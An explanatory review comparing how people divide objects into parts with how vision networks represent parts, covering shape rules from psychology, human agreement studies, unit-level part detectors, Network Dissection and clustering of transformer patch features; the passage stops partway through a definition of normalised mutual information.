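# Do trained vision networks divide objects into the same parts that people do?

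## How people divide objects, and what sharing their parts would mean

People see most objects as arrangements of parts. A bicycle has two wheels, a frame, a saddle and a handlebar, and a mug has a body and a handle. Hardly anyone would count half a wheel plus a length of frame as a part of a bicycle, although that region is as much a physical piece of it as the saddle is. Psychologists have studied for decades how people arrive at these divisions. Artificial neural networks can now recognise bicycles and mugs in photographs, but they are usually trained only on images, perhaps with the names of the objects in them, and are given no information about parts. Do they still learn to divide a bicycle where a person would?

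Whether a vision network divides objects into the same parts as people do affects how well people can understand and direct it. If something inside the network stands for "wheel" and covers the region a person would call the wheel, then a person can write a rule about wheels and check whether the network follows it. If the network divides the image in some other way, a rule about wheels may not correspond to anything inside it.

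The standard for comparison is how people divide objects, so a part here means a region of an object that people treat as a unit. A cut is natural if it divides an object where people see one part end and the next begin, and unnatural if it falls anywhere else.

### Two rules about shape

One family of theories starts from a list of shapes. Biederman (1987) proposed that people recognise objects as combinations of a few dozen simple solids, called geons, much as all the words in a language are made from a few dozen sounds. The weakness of this approach is that the list can leave out shapes that real parts have. Singh and Hoffman (2001) point out in *Part-based representations of visual shape and implications for visual cognition* that no geon has a rounded tip, although fingers and toes do.

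Hoffman and Richards (1984), in *Parts of recognition*, looked for the boundaries of parts instead of their shapes. They began from the fact that when two solids are pushed into each other at random, their surfaces almost always meet in a crease that points into the combined object, like the one around the base of a candle stuck in a cake. They claimed that inward creases reliably mark where one thing stops and another starts, and that human vision uses them to find parts. They did not suppose that every part forms by joining separate solids (a nose was never separate from its face). On a smooth object the crease softens into a valley, and the boundary runs along the line where the valley bends most sharply.

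For a flat silhouette this becomes a statement about curvature, which measures how sharply an outline bends. If the outline runs anticlockwise through points (x, y), its curvature is

κ = (x′y″ − y′x″) / (x′² + y′²)^(3/2),

where the primes mark first and second derivatives along the curve. A circle of radius r has κ = 1/r all the way round, so tight bends have large values. The sign is positive where the outline bulges outwards and negative where it dips inwards. The minima rule places part boundaries at the negative minima of curvature, which are the points of sharpest bend within the dips. Sharp inward corners count too.

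A cross with an upright 4 cm wide and a crossbar 2 cm high has twelve corners. The eight that point outwards play no role in the minima rule. The four that point inwards, where the bars meet, are the boundary points, and they form the corners of a rectangle 4 cm wide and 2 cm high. The rule doesn't specify how to connect these points with cuts. Two horizontal cuts of 4 cm would take off the top and bottom of the upright, and two vertical cuts of 2 cm would take off the arms.

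Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman, in *Parsing silhouettes*, filled the gap with the short-cut rule, under which people divide a silhouette by the shortest cuts available, other things being equal. On the card cross, the rule selects the 2 cm lines, which leave a whole upright with an arm on either side, as people see it. To count as a cut, a line must be straight, join two points on the outline, at least one of them in an inward dip, and cross an axis of local symmetry, which is roughly the line down the middle of a limb. Without the last condition, the shortest cut would often be a nick in one edge. The reason for preferring short cuts again comes from solids. When a thin rod passes through a thick one, the creases run around the thin rod, not the thick one, so the shorter lines in the silhouette are more likely to mark a real join.

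Both rules have support from experiments on simple shapes. Singh and Hoffman review a test in which people marked part boundaries on three-dimensional surfaces on a screen. Of the marks, 81 per cent fell at negative minima and 10 per cent at the sharpest outward bends, though only eight people took part. The minima rule also divides the same line into different parts depending on which side is the object, because an inward dip in the shape on one side is an outward bulge in the shape on the other. Hoffman tested this with wavy-edged half-moons, asking people which of two looked more like a third. One had the same edge as the third but lay on the opposite side of it, and the other had an altered edge, with the same bumps but two of them swapped. People chose the half-moon with the altered edge 94 per cent of the time.

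To test the short-cut rule, Singh and colleagues asked 43 students to divide 27 crosses of varying proportions into three parts with a ruler, four times each. More than 99.9 per cent of the responses were one of the two pairs of cuts described above. The students preferred the shorter pair, and the areas of the pieces affected their choice only when the two pairs were equally long. The instructions required two cuts on every cross, so the experiment tests where people cut, not whether they would have cut at all.

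### Parts with a shape and parts with a name

The two rules use only the outline. They define geometric parts, which an object has because of its shape, regardless of what it is for or what people call it. Semantic parts are the ones that people have a name for and that an annotator can trace in a picture. The handle of a mug is both kinds of part, because it meets the body at deep concavities and has a name. The lobes of a lettuce are geometric parts that nobody has named. The neck of a bottle is a semantic part, but it may widen into the body so gently that the outline has no obvious place to cut.

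Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, observed that the name of a part usually refers to both its appearance and its function. "Handle", for example, suggests both an elongated shape that fits the hand and the act of gripping it. Such parts are central to what people know about everyday things. In lists of attributes for objects like chairs, guitars and apples, 64 per cent of the entries were parts, compared with 20 per cent for broad classes like furniture and fruit.

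People agree less on which parts are important. When 15 people rated how good a part each item on a list was, their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (1 would be perfect agreement), ranged from 0.21 for the parts of a truck to 0.66 for those of a saw. How much function influences people's judgments also varies between groups. Tilbe, Bohnemeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Part-Whole Categorization Is Culture-Specific*, asked people to judge the similarity of object parts when shape favoured one answer and function another. Speakers of American English differed significantly from speakers of two indigenous languages of Mexico. "The parts that people see" therefore means the parts that the particular people studied see, and most of the figures below come from students and annotators.

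### How far people agree

In *Segmentation of object outlines into parts*, De Winter and Wagemans (2006) tested how well the rules hold for shapes more complicated than a cross. They used 88 outlines of everyday objects and recruited 201 first-year psychology students in Leuven. Half of the outlines were easy to recognise (at least 70 per cent of people in an earlier study had identified them) and half were hard (fewer than 30 per cent had). They matched the two halves for the number of times the outline switches between bulging and dipping. Each student received 22 outlines, tried to name each object, and then divided it into its salient or important parts by drawing lines that each crossed the outline at exactly two places.

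The setting did not encourage careful work, and the researchers discarded 21.4 per cent of the data. That left 10,773 cuts, about three per drawing, with roughly 40 usable drawings of each outline. About 36 per cent of these cuts were made in the same place by at least ten people, allowing a tolerance of about 1 per cent of the outline's length. They amount to 188 distinct cuts, or about two per object, and each was drawn by 21 people on average, around half of those who could have drawn it. If the minimum is five people, the share rises to 49 per cent. People thus agree on a few cuts per object and vary widely in the rest. The common cuts tend to separate long parts that stick out, and the size of a part relative to the object made almost no difference.

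An earlier and much smaller study, Siddiqi, Tresness and Kimia (1996), gives a higher figure, according to De Winter and Wagemans's summary of its results. Fourteen people drew part lines on silhouettes, and 11 of the 14 agreed on 81 per cent of the lines for meaningless shapes and 60 per cent for animals and a leaf. Five people who repeated the task reproduced their own lines 87 per cent of the time on the meaningless shapes and 72 per cent on the natural ones. These numbers depend on how near two lines must be to count as the same, which the study did not specify. Still, it makes little sense to expect a network to match 95 per cent of people's lines on natural shapes if people match only 72 per cent of their own.

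The Leuven data support the minima rule, although the rule usually locates one end of a cut and something else often determines the other. Of all the points where a cut met the outline, 74 per cent lay in inward-curving stretches, which make up only 38 per cent of the outlines, and about 44 per cent lay within ten pixels of a negative minimum. Two thirds of the cuts had a negative minimum at one or both ends, but only 22 per cent joined two minima. The rule fits better where people agree. Of the 188 common cuts, 87 per cent touched at least one minimum and 44 per cent joined two.

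People divide objects at inward bends in particular, even though outward bends are also salient. In *Perceptual saliency of points along the contour of everyday objects*, De Winter and Wagemans had 161 people mark salient points on 260 outlines, and the marks were concentrated near strong bends of both kinds.

People tended to follow the short-cut rule, but there were clear exceptions. They agreed more on shorter cuts, but sometimes made a longer one because of symmetry or because the cut continued an existing edge. Some of the exceptions seem to come from knowing what the object is. On the outline of a door key, four boundary points lay at roughly equal distances from one another, so cuts along the key should have been about as common as cuts across it. Most people cut across, separating the part that turns the lock from the part that the fingers hold. Several people cut off the head of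 a fish at a place where the outline hardly bends. On a bent arm, people cut diagonally, from the crook to the point of the elbow, although the short-cut rule favours a line straight across the limb. On plain L-shapes, in the experiments by Singh and colleagues, only 2.4 per cent of cuts were diagonal. People know that an arm has a joint at the elbow, which seems to explain the difference.

Recognisable outlines also received more cuts than the others (6,085 against 4,688), and people chose the same points on them more consistently. Knowledge of the objects could explain this, but so could shape, because the recognisable outlines also had deeper concavities and more parts that stick out. The design cannot separate the two explanations. De Winter and Wagemans judged the influence of knowledge to be moderate. They added that much of what people seem to supply from knowledge when they divide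 an outline would be visible in the real object, which has colour, texture and movement. Networks work from photographs, which show colour and texture, so a network could separate the head of a fish from its body without any knowledge of fish.

For photographs, the usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU). Annotators draw a region round a named thing, and IoU is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Identical regions score 1. People agree well on whole objects. In the *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), five annotators who outlined the same 940 objects reached an average of 0.90. Parts are harder, partly because many have no definite edge. *PartImageNet* (2021), a collection of images with outlined parts, describes the border between head and body as a persistent problem for its annotators. In *Hierarchical Instance Tracking to Balance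 Privacy Preservation with Accessible Information* (2025), two people's outlines were highly similar for 67.8 per cent of the parts present, and the rest had to go to a reviewer. *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset on children's behaviour, reports agreement on rectangular boxes of about 0.89 for faces, 0.66 to 0.69 for children's hands, and 0.81 overall. Boxes are a crude test, and the same slip of the mouse lowers the score more for a small hand than for a face. Even so, a network that scores 0.7 against a person's region on a small part may be doing about as well as a second person would.

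The ceiling varies with the task, so a network's score means little without the human score on the same task. For freely drawn cuts, the ceiling is between one half and four fifths, depending on the shapes and the tolerance. For named parts in photographs, it depends heavily on the part.

### What there is to compare in a network

A vision network turns an image into an answer through a sequence of layers, each made up of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers produced by the previous layer and passes it through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation for that image. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's final output is close to a target.

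The two network designs that matter here are convolutional networks and vision transformers. In a convolutional network, a unit is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image and produces a map of how strongly its pattern is present at each place. Filters in early layers typically respond to edges and colours, while those in later layers draw on larger regions and can respond to more complex things. The later layers are therefore the natural place to look for a wheel detector. A vision transformer first cuts the image into small square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, gives a 16-by-16 grid of 256 patches. Each patch has its own vector of several hundred numbers or more, called the patch feature, and at every layer each patch can take in information from all the others. By the late layers, the feature of a patch on the saddle reflects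 both the saddle and its surroundings. Parts built from whole patches can follow a boundary only to the nearest square, which is coarser than a line drawn by hand.

Training differs too. A network trained with labels learns to predict the object's name, so training favours detecting wheels only in so far as they help to tell bicycles from other things. A self-supervised network trains on images alone. In DINO, a widely used self-supervised method, the network receives differently cropped and recoloured versions of one image, and training makes its outputs for them more similar. As with labels, the training target doesn't specify parts.

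Self-supervised training produces features that capture whole objects. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026), people judged whether two dots on a photograph of a natural scene lay on the same object. Researchers then tried to predict these judgements from models' patch features, and transformers trained with DINO came closest to people of the models compared. This result doesn't show whether the features also distinguish the parts of an object, because the task counts a dot on a bicycle's wheel and a dot on its saddle as "same".

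Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what the features contain. They freeze the network, collect its features f for many patches, and use human labels to fit a weight vector w and a constant b such that w·f + b is positive for patches on a wheel and negative for all others. If the probe also works on new images, the features encode the distinction in a simple form. But the labels came from people, and the network itself may not use the distinction.

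### Five meanings of "the same parts"

The last point is the reason why the title question has no single test. To say that a network has the same parts as people can mean at least five things:

1. Can the parts be read out of the network? A linear probe that finds wheels in new photographs would show it.
2. Does the network have dedicated detectors for them? That would take a unit that is active on wheels and on little else, which researchers can check against the part outlines that annotators have drawn.
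3. Do the network's own groupings end at the same boundaries? Here nobody supplies labels. A clustering method sorts the patch features by likeness, and the question is whether the edges of the clusters fall where people would cut.
4. Do its similarities respect those boundaries? If they do, an object cut at a natural place should stay closer to the original, in the network's features, than one cut at an unnatural place. In people, the speed of visual search for cut objects gives a comparable measure.
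5. Do its decisions depend on the parts? Then removing the wheels from a picture, or altering them, should change the answer "bicycle" in a way that the loss of an equal area elsewhere does not.

The same network can pass the read-out test but fail the test of decisions. Suppose that every bicycle in the training images is on a road. The network might learn to label an image "bicycle" whenever it contains a road, even though its features still hold enough information about wheels for a probe to find them.

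In a real case, too, a system can make accurate decisions from parts that only loosely match the ones people see. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a system that divides birds in photographs into parts of its own and then classifies the birds from those parts. With only the parts as input, it was right 90.6 per cent of the time, against 92.0 per cent for the full version, which also has access to how the parts relate. The researchers compared the parts with points that annotators had marked on the birds' anatomy, using the adjusted Rand index, on which 0 is chance and 100 a perfect match. The coarse parts scored 33, and when the system divided them further, the score rose to 51. The test is also lenient, because marked points show which features of the bird fall together in one part but not where that part's border runs.

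*AtomEx* (2026), a method that explains a vision transformer's decisions through groups of image regions, gives a milder version of the same result. For two kinds of object, a beagle and a school bus, the groups that counted in favour of the answer lay on annotated parts 90 to 95 per cent of the time, although those parts covered only about half of the picture. The groups' division of the object matched the annotated division far better than chance, but poorly in absolute terms. Part of the mismatch arises because the method used ten groups, while the annotators had outlined four or six parts. Even a division that followed every human boundary would lose marks on this measure if it also split the beagle's body in two.

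## Single units as part detectors

The simplest way for a network to share a part with people would be to have a single unit that detects it. Early visualizations of convolutional networks suggested that such units are common. Researchers looked up the photographs that activated a filter most and often found the same part in all of them. But those few photographs are poor evidence of how the filter responds to the rest.

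In 2016 and 2017 two groups replaced these impressions with counts. They tested AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the main image-recognition competition of 2012, and its convolutional successors from the next few years. These networks are now outdated, but much of the evidence still comes from them because the tests of units in vision transformers described below don't count parts separately.

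### From activation to score

To test a unit, researchers use photographs in which annotators have outlined the parts. They run the network on each photograph and record how active the unit is at every position. They keep only the strong responses, map them back to a region of the photograph, and compare that region with the annotated part, usually by intersection over union.

Suppose a bicycle wheel fits in a box 100 pixels square, and the box derived from the unit's response is the same size but 40 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 60 × 100 = 6,000 pixels and together cover 14,000, so the IoU is 6,000/14,000, or 0.43. If the error grows to 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 5,000/15,000, or 0.33. A common threshold for parts is 0.4, so the first box would pass and the second would fail.

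This score measures one response in one photograph. A good wheel detector must also find most wheels and seldom respond to anything else, and average precision (AP) measures both. The researcher ranks all the unit's responses from strongest to weakest and marks each as a hit or a miss. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of responses so far that are hits, and recall is the share of all wheels found so far.

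A unit can respond to most wheels and still be a very bad wheel detector. In a test set with four wheels, for example, a unit's first, third and fourth responses might be hits, while it misses one wheel entirely. Precision is then 1 at the first hit, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. In its plain form, average precision (AP) is the mean of these values over all four wheels, with a zero for the missing one: (1 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.60, or 60 per cent. If the three hits came in 10th, 20th and 30th place instead, recall would still be 75 per cent, but precision at each hit would be only 0.1, and AP would drop to 7.5 per cent.

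### A third of the parts, with help

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, ran this test on PASCAL-Part, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the parts of objects pixel by pixel. They merged closely related parts, such as left and right wheels, and dropped tiny or rare parts, which left 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. They drew a box around each outline and compared boxes, so the test measures whether a filter can locate a part, not whether it follows the part's edge.

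The study mainly tested a version of AlexNet further trained to locate objects. The test conditions made it much easier for its filters to succeed as part detectors. Each input was cropped around the right object, so a candidate filter for "cow's head" was never tested on a field or a car. The network had also trained on these photographs. Two other aids made a bigger difference.

The first was box regression. A filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to a square region that covers most of the object, which is far too large for an ear and the wrong shape for a leg. For each pair of filter and part, the researchers fitted a linear formula that converted the position of a response and the activations around it into a box of the right size. If a filter always fires at the same place relative to the wheel, the formula can recover the wheel. The second aid was to combine several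 filters. A genetic algorithm started from 200 random combinations, then recombined and altered the best of them for 100 rounds to search for the combination with the highest AP.

In the last convolutional layer, the best single filter for each part reached a mean average precision of 6.1 per cent without box regression and 19.0 per cent with it. Optimised teams of about 19 filters each reached 24.2 per cent. Teams of the individually best filters did no better than one filter, because those filters tended to respond to the same view of the part.

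The researchers counted a part as present if its team of filters exceeded 30 per cent average precision, a threshold they regarded as generous. Of the 105 parts, 34 met it. A total of 71 passed a looser test, which required only recall above 50 per cent and ignored false alarms. For many parts, then, AlexNet has filters that respond to most examples but also to much else.

Scores varied widely between the parts of a bicycle. The wheel scored above 60 per cent, but the handlebar scored only about 10, the saddle under 5 and the chainwheel under 4. A person asked to name the parts of a bicycle would quickly mention the saddle and handlebar. The best case for a single unit was the human head, where one filter scored 58 per cent and the genetic algorithm could not improve the score by adding others.

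Large parts scored higher than small ones, with a correlation of 0.7 between AP and a part's size relative to its object. People's heads and the wheels of bicycles and motorcycles were among the exceptions, scoring around 60 per cent while covering only about a fifth of the object. The test itself probably explains some of the correlation. In AlexNet's first layer, a filter covers a window 11 pixels wide and responds to little more than an edge or a patch of colour. With regression, the best such filter still scored 73 per cent on the body of a bottle, 49 on a horse's torso and 43 on a cow's. These filters cannot be recognising torsos, but the input was always a crop of the animal and a torso fills much of that crop, so a box of typical size in a typical place will often overlap the torso enough to pass. Some of the 34 successes may therefore reflect the position of a large part more than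 any filter's response to it.

The training task also affected the results. VGG-16, a deeper network with 16 layers, reached a mean AP of 26.1 per cent after the same training in locating objects, and 22.1 per cent after training only to name them. For AlexNet, the figures were 24.2 and 23.2 per cent. An AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, such as beaches and kitchens, reached 18.1 per cent. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues concluded that a network learns parts to the extent that its task requires them.

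### What people saw in the filters

PASCAL-Part leaves out many parts, including the door handles of cars, so a filter could respond to a real part without being counted as a part detector. So in a second experiment, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues asked people what the filters responded to. For each of the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and each kind of object, an annotator saw the ten photographs with the highest activations, with the active areas highlighted. If the highlights covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten, the annotator named it. Two experts shared the work, and they chose the same type of answer on 79 per cent of the questions that both answered.

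For an average kind of object, only 7 per cent of the filters, or about 18, responded to a semantic part. Another 3 per cent responded to background such as grass or road, and 10 per cent to something else. This last group includes regions people would not call parts: a piece of one part, several parts together, or an area straddling the object and its background. Most of the remaining filters showed no pattern the annotators could recognise.

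Part detectors are more common among the filters that matter most to the network's answer. The researchers switched off each filter in turn and measured how far the score for the correct object fell. On average, nine filters per kind of object had a clear effect, and 40 per cent of these responded to a semantic part. That is only about four filters, but the share is far higher than 7 per cent, and it may explain why researchers who looked at striking examples thought part detectors were everywhere. Another 30 per cent responded consistently to other things, mostly pieces or assemblies of parts. Some bicycle filters responded only to the bottom of the wheel, and one bird filter responded to the wing and tail together. Switching off filters does not show whether the answer depends on the part itself, because testing that requires changing the image.

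The two experiments mostly agreed on which parts were present. Of the 34 parts that passed the AP test, 24 also appeared in the annotators' answers. Four of the other ten were animal torsos. PASCAL-Part treats the torso as one part, but when the annotators looked at the highlighted areas, they wrote "back" or "belly". Box regression would explain the difference. A filter that responds to a cow's back fires at a fixed place relative to the torso, so box regression can stretch its response into a box around the whole torso. The AP test then counts the filter as a torso detector, although a person looking at the raw response sees a back.

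The filters divided the cow more finely than PASCAL-Part does, but still into parts that people ordinarily name, such as "back" and "belly". The annotators also found 29 parts that PASCAL-Part lacks, among them the hub and spokes of a bicycle and the neck and shoulder of a bottle. Human judgement was an easier test than AP, and 59 of the annotated parts passed it, compared with 34 for AP. It was easier because it used only the ten strongest responses for each kind of object, and because annotators chose the name after seeing the region, when almost any region of a cow has some name.

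Only some filters detected the same part across different kinds of object. One located wheels on several kinds of vehicle, while another responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead started from each unit and looked for the concept that matched it best, whether a part or anything else. Their image collection, Broden, combines several annotated datasets, including PASCAL-Part. It covers 584 kinds of object, 234 kinds of part and 47 textures, along with scenes, materials and colours.

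To label a unit, the method records its activation at every position in every image. It sets a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed, enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image, and keeps the area above the threshold. It then computes the IoU between this area and each concept, summing the shared area and the combined area separately over all images. The unit gets the label of the best-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

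That threshold is very low. Two regions of equal size reach 0.04 when they share just under 8 per cent of their area. The threshold is low partly because the method fixes the size of a unit's region in advance. If a concept covers 20 times as much area as the unit's strongest responses, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05 even when all of those responses fall inside it. A label in Network Dissection therefore means only that a unit's strongest responses favour a concept, and they may come nowhere near outlining it.

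Parts were a small minority of the labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, breaks down the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. People could make sense of 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. Of these, 114 were object units, 23 were texture units and 16 were part units. The first two layers had no part units, and the third and fourth had 13 and 17. Broden also contains fewer parts than objects, but its ratio is about two to five, compared with about one to seven among the units in the last layer.

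The choice of task explains some of this. Objects are more directly useful than parts for recognising a scene, since a bed suggests a bedroom. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a revised version of the method to a VGG-16 trained on scenes. Units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Parts were most numerous two layers earlier, with 25 kinds. They also examined a network that generates pictures of kitchens. Its layer with the most labelled concepts had 41 part units and 19 object units, evidently because parts are more useful for drawing objects than for recognising scenes.

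To test the labels, raters looked at 15 images for each unit, with the active patches highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. For the last layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, they accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels and 91 per cent of descriptions written by people. For part units alone, the figures were 75 and 88 per cent, but there were only 16 of these units, so one label shifts either figure by about six points. The raters judged only the strongest responses, so their approval does not mean that the unit responds to the part wherever it appears.

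A more basic worry is that, with more than a thousand concepts and a low threshold, the method might find a label for any arbitrary mixture of units. To check, Bau and colleagues rotated the layer's activations. The activations of its 256 units at one position form a vector f, and multiplying f by a random rotation matrix Q gives 256 new values, each a mixture of all the old ones. With two units, one for wheels (w) and one for grass (g), a rotation by 45 degrees gives (w + g)/√2 and (g − w)/√2, neither of which represents wheels alone. The rotation loses no information, because the opposite rotation recovers w and g exactly, and a network that applied the opposite rotation before its next layer would give the same answers as before.

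After a full rotation of the activation space, the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. Arbitrary directions in that space therefore match fewer concepts than the original units do, which means training had aligned some concepts with single units. The count covered concepts of every kind, so it does not show the effect on part units alone.

The same experiment shows that a network can be accurate without this alignment. Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of a scene network on rotated activations, and its accuracy was 51.7 per cent, compared with 51.9 for the unrotated version. Ordinary training choices can also reduce this alignment. Batch normalisation, a widely used technique that rescales activations during training, left far fewer labelled units in AlexNet without reducing its accuracy.

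### Parts spread over many units

If a network can work equally well with its concepts mixed across units, a search through single units may miss some of its parts. This is the main objection to using the counts above to measure how many parts a network has. For example, one unit might respond to wheels and legs, and another to wheels and windows. Each would score badly on AP as a wheel detector. But if both are active at the same place, there is very probably a wheel there, and later layers can use the combination as easily as a dedicated unit.

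*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that a network that represents more features than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, so neurons must respond to several features. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that polysemantic neurons also arise in networks with capacity to spare, and that rotating cleanly separated features can be enough to produce them. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

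In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single filters with weighted combinations of filters in AlexNet. For each of 682 concepts in the Broden dataset, they found the single filter whose strong responses best matched the annotated region. They then fitted a weight for every filter in the layer, so that the weighted sum of the responses predicted which positions belonged to the concept. On new images, the weighted sum did at least as well as the best filter for 76 per cent of concepts in the last convolutional layer and 92 per cent in the first. It did worse mostly on concepts with few examples or very small regions, for which the fitting was unreliable.

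They also varied the number of filters allowed, and results were best with about eight for parts and about 16 for objects. Eight is only a rough figure, because adding more filters made the fitting unstable on small regions. Filters also served several concepts. One that responded to the torsos of farm animals was among the best for sheep, horses and cows. For many images of a concept such as "dog", the best single filter gave no overlap at all, a weakness that didn't show in its top-scoring images.

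The filter teams in the PASCAL-Part experiment do not answer the objection, because a team's detections were all the detections of its members put together. In the example above, a team of the two units would respond to wheels, legs and windows, so its precision would be poor. Only a rule that requires both units to be active can pick out the wheels, and the genetic algorithm could not express such a rule, although a weighted sum can.

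Spread-out coding may also explain an apparent weakness of early self-supervised networks. Zhou and colleagues found many texture detectors but few object detectors in versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or adding colour to grey ones. Fong and Vedaldi found that combining filters improved results five- to six-fold in networks of this type, compared with two- to four-fold in networks trained with labels. Some of the missing concepts were apparently present in combinations of filters.

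The objection weakens the inference from a missing detector to a missing part, but the detectors that researchers did find, such as the one for human heads, are still good evidence. A weighted sum fitted to annotated wheels is a kind of linear probe, so its success shows only that the part can be read from the network's activations, not that the network itself divides the object there.

### Larger networks and transformers

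Larger networks have more units, so each unit might respond to a more clearly defined feature. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using 767 units from nine networks. The oldest was GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from the same period as VGG-16, and the others included a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more.

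People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were slightly harder. These tests used the most extreme images. When the researchers repeated the experiment on two of the networks with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activations, performance dropped sharply. Seeing a unit's strongest responses evidently does little to help people predict the rest of its behaviour, so the ten-photograph test of AlexNet's filters should be interpreted with caution too.

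In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled the units of four vision transformers, including DINOv2. For each unit, they took the images that activate it most and used CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, to find the common English word that fits those images best. The labels were mostly colours in early layers, while middle layers had many textures and late layers had many objects and living things. This order is much the same as in convolutional networks, although nothing in a transformer's design requires it.

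The study does not show how many of these units detect parts. It has no category for part detectors, and because its method matches words to whole images, a unit that responds to wheels could easily receive the same label as one that responds to entire bicycles. The researchers treated units as reliably labelled if they scored above their layer's mean, which left between 309 and 331 of the 768 units per layer, on average. This count therefore does not measure how many units have a clear meaning.

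Other work suggests that individual transformer units are harder to interpret. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes them as more polysemantic than the units of convolutional networks. Its raters also found the transformer units less interpretable at every layer than features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from many units together.

Another response is to keep the single unit but give it a more complex label. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) searches for the logical combination of concepts, such as "(Cat OR Car) AND White", that has the highest IoU with a unit's activations. The AlexNet filter that responded to different things on cars, cows and cats might be labeled "wheel OR leg OR paw". This label would be more accurate than any single word, but it would also confirm that the filter does not follow a division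 that people make.

Such searches still need someone to outline the concepts in the photographs. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) instead use a segmentation model to outline whatever the user names, so one could test for spokes or door handles without annotating any photographs. Because the outlines come from another trained network, a high score shows agreement with people only to the extent that those outlines match the ones people would draw.

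## Parts found by grouping patch features

A network can hold information about a part without having a single unit for it, so a fairer search looks at many units at once. Clustering does this without labels by grouping similar feature vectors from patches in many photographs. If one group covers wheels and stops at their edges, the network's features already separated wheels from their surroundings.

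### Clusters in a convolutional network

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, tried this on VGG-16. They cropped photographs of six kinds of vehicle, recorded the activations of a whole layer at many positions, and grouped these vectors with k-means. This algorithm starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They then used each centre as a part detector that responded more strongly to new vectors closer to it.

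For seven marked parts of cars, the best cluster for each part reached a mean average precision of 45 per cent, compared with 38 for the best single filter and 58 for a classifier trained on labelled examples. On bicycles, the best clusters scored 78 per cent for the wheel, 57 for the saddle and 30 for the handlebar. The location criterion was loose, since a detection could count as correct up to 56 pixels from the marked point in images whose shorter side was 224 pixels.

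There were at least four times as many clusters as annotated parts, and several clusters often covered different areas of the same part. Other clusters responded to two or more parts that look alike, such as the side and front windows of a car, and some responded to sky or railway track. In *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction*, Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021) found that when a feature's window covered two parts in VGG-19, a related and slightly deeper network, clustering sometimes grouped the borders between parts together instead of the parts themselves.

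### The same idea in a transformer

In a vision transformer the grid of patches stays equally fine through all the layers, so late features are still tied to small areas of the image. Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*, used this to find parts with DINO, without any further training. Their procedure has become the standard baseline:

1. Run every photograph through the frozen network and keep one vector per patch. Amir and colleagues took the "keys", which the network computes when patches exchange information, and let the patches overlap to get a finer grid.
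2. Isolate the object. They clustered the patches from all the photographs together and kept the clusters to which the network gave most attention in most of the photographs. Later studies often use a separate segmentation model for this step.
3. Cluster the remaining patches again, with K set to the number of parts wanted. All the photographs share one pool, so a wing in one image can join the same cluster as a wing in another.
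4. Compare the clusters with the parts that annotators have marked.

The second step works because the largest difference among the features is usually between object and background. The third step looks for smaller differences within the object.

Given only a picture of a bicycle and one of a unicycle, the method found tyres, spokes, frame and saddle in both. On 1,500 photographs of animal faces, it put ears in one cluster and foreheads in another across species. The type of training affected the grouping. When Amir and colleagues plotted features from 50 photographs of five kinds of animal, DINO's features grouped mostly by body part, while those of a transformer with the same design and training images, but trained to predict labels, grouped mostly by animal. This is a visual impression from a two-dimensional plot, but it makes sense, because training a network to name the animal favours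 similar features for a cow's leg and the rest of the cow.

### Scoring clusters against human parts

Clusters have no names, and there may be more or fewer of them than there are annotated parts. One early solution was to predict the positions of marked points, such as a bird's beak, from the positions of the clusters. Choudhury and colleagues showed that this is a poor measure of the quality of the parts, because a single known point predicted the others better than the output of any earlier unsupervised method did. They proposed two other measures, which most later studies use.

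Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much a patch's cluster reveals about its part. Let P be the annotated part of a randomly chosen patch and C its cluster. The entropy H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the parts, measures in bits how uncertain the part is when the cluster is unknown. The mutual information I(P; C) = H(P) + H(C) − H(P, C) is the amount by which knowing the cluster reduces this uncertainty. A common version of NMI divides it by the average of the two entropies:

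NMI = 2 I(P; C) / (H(P) + H(C)).

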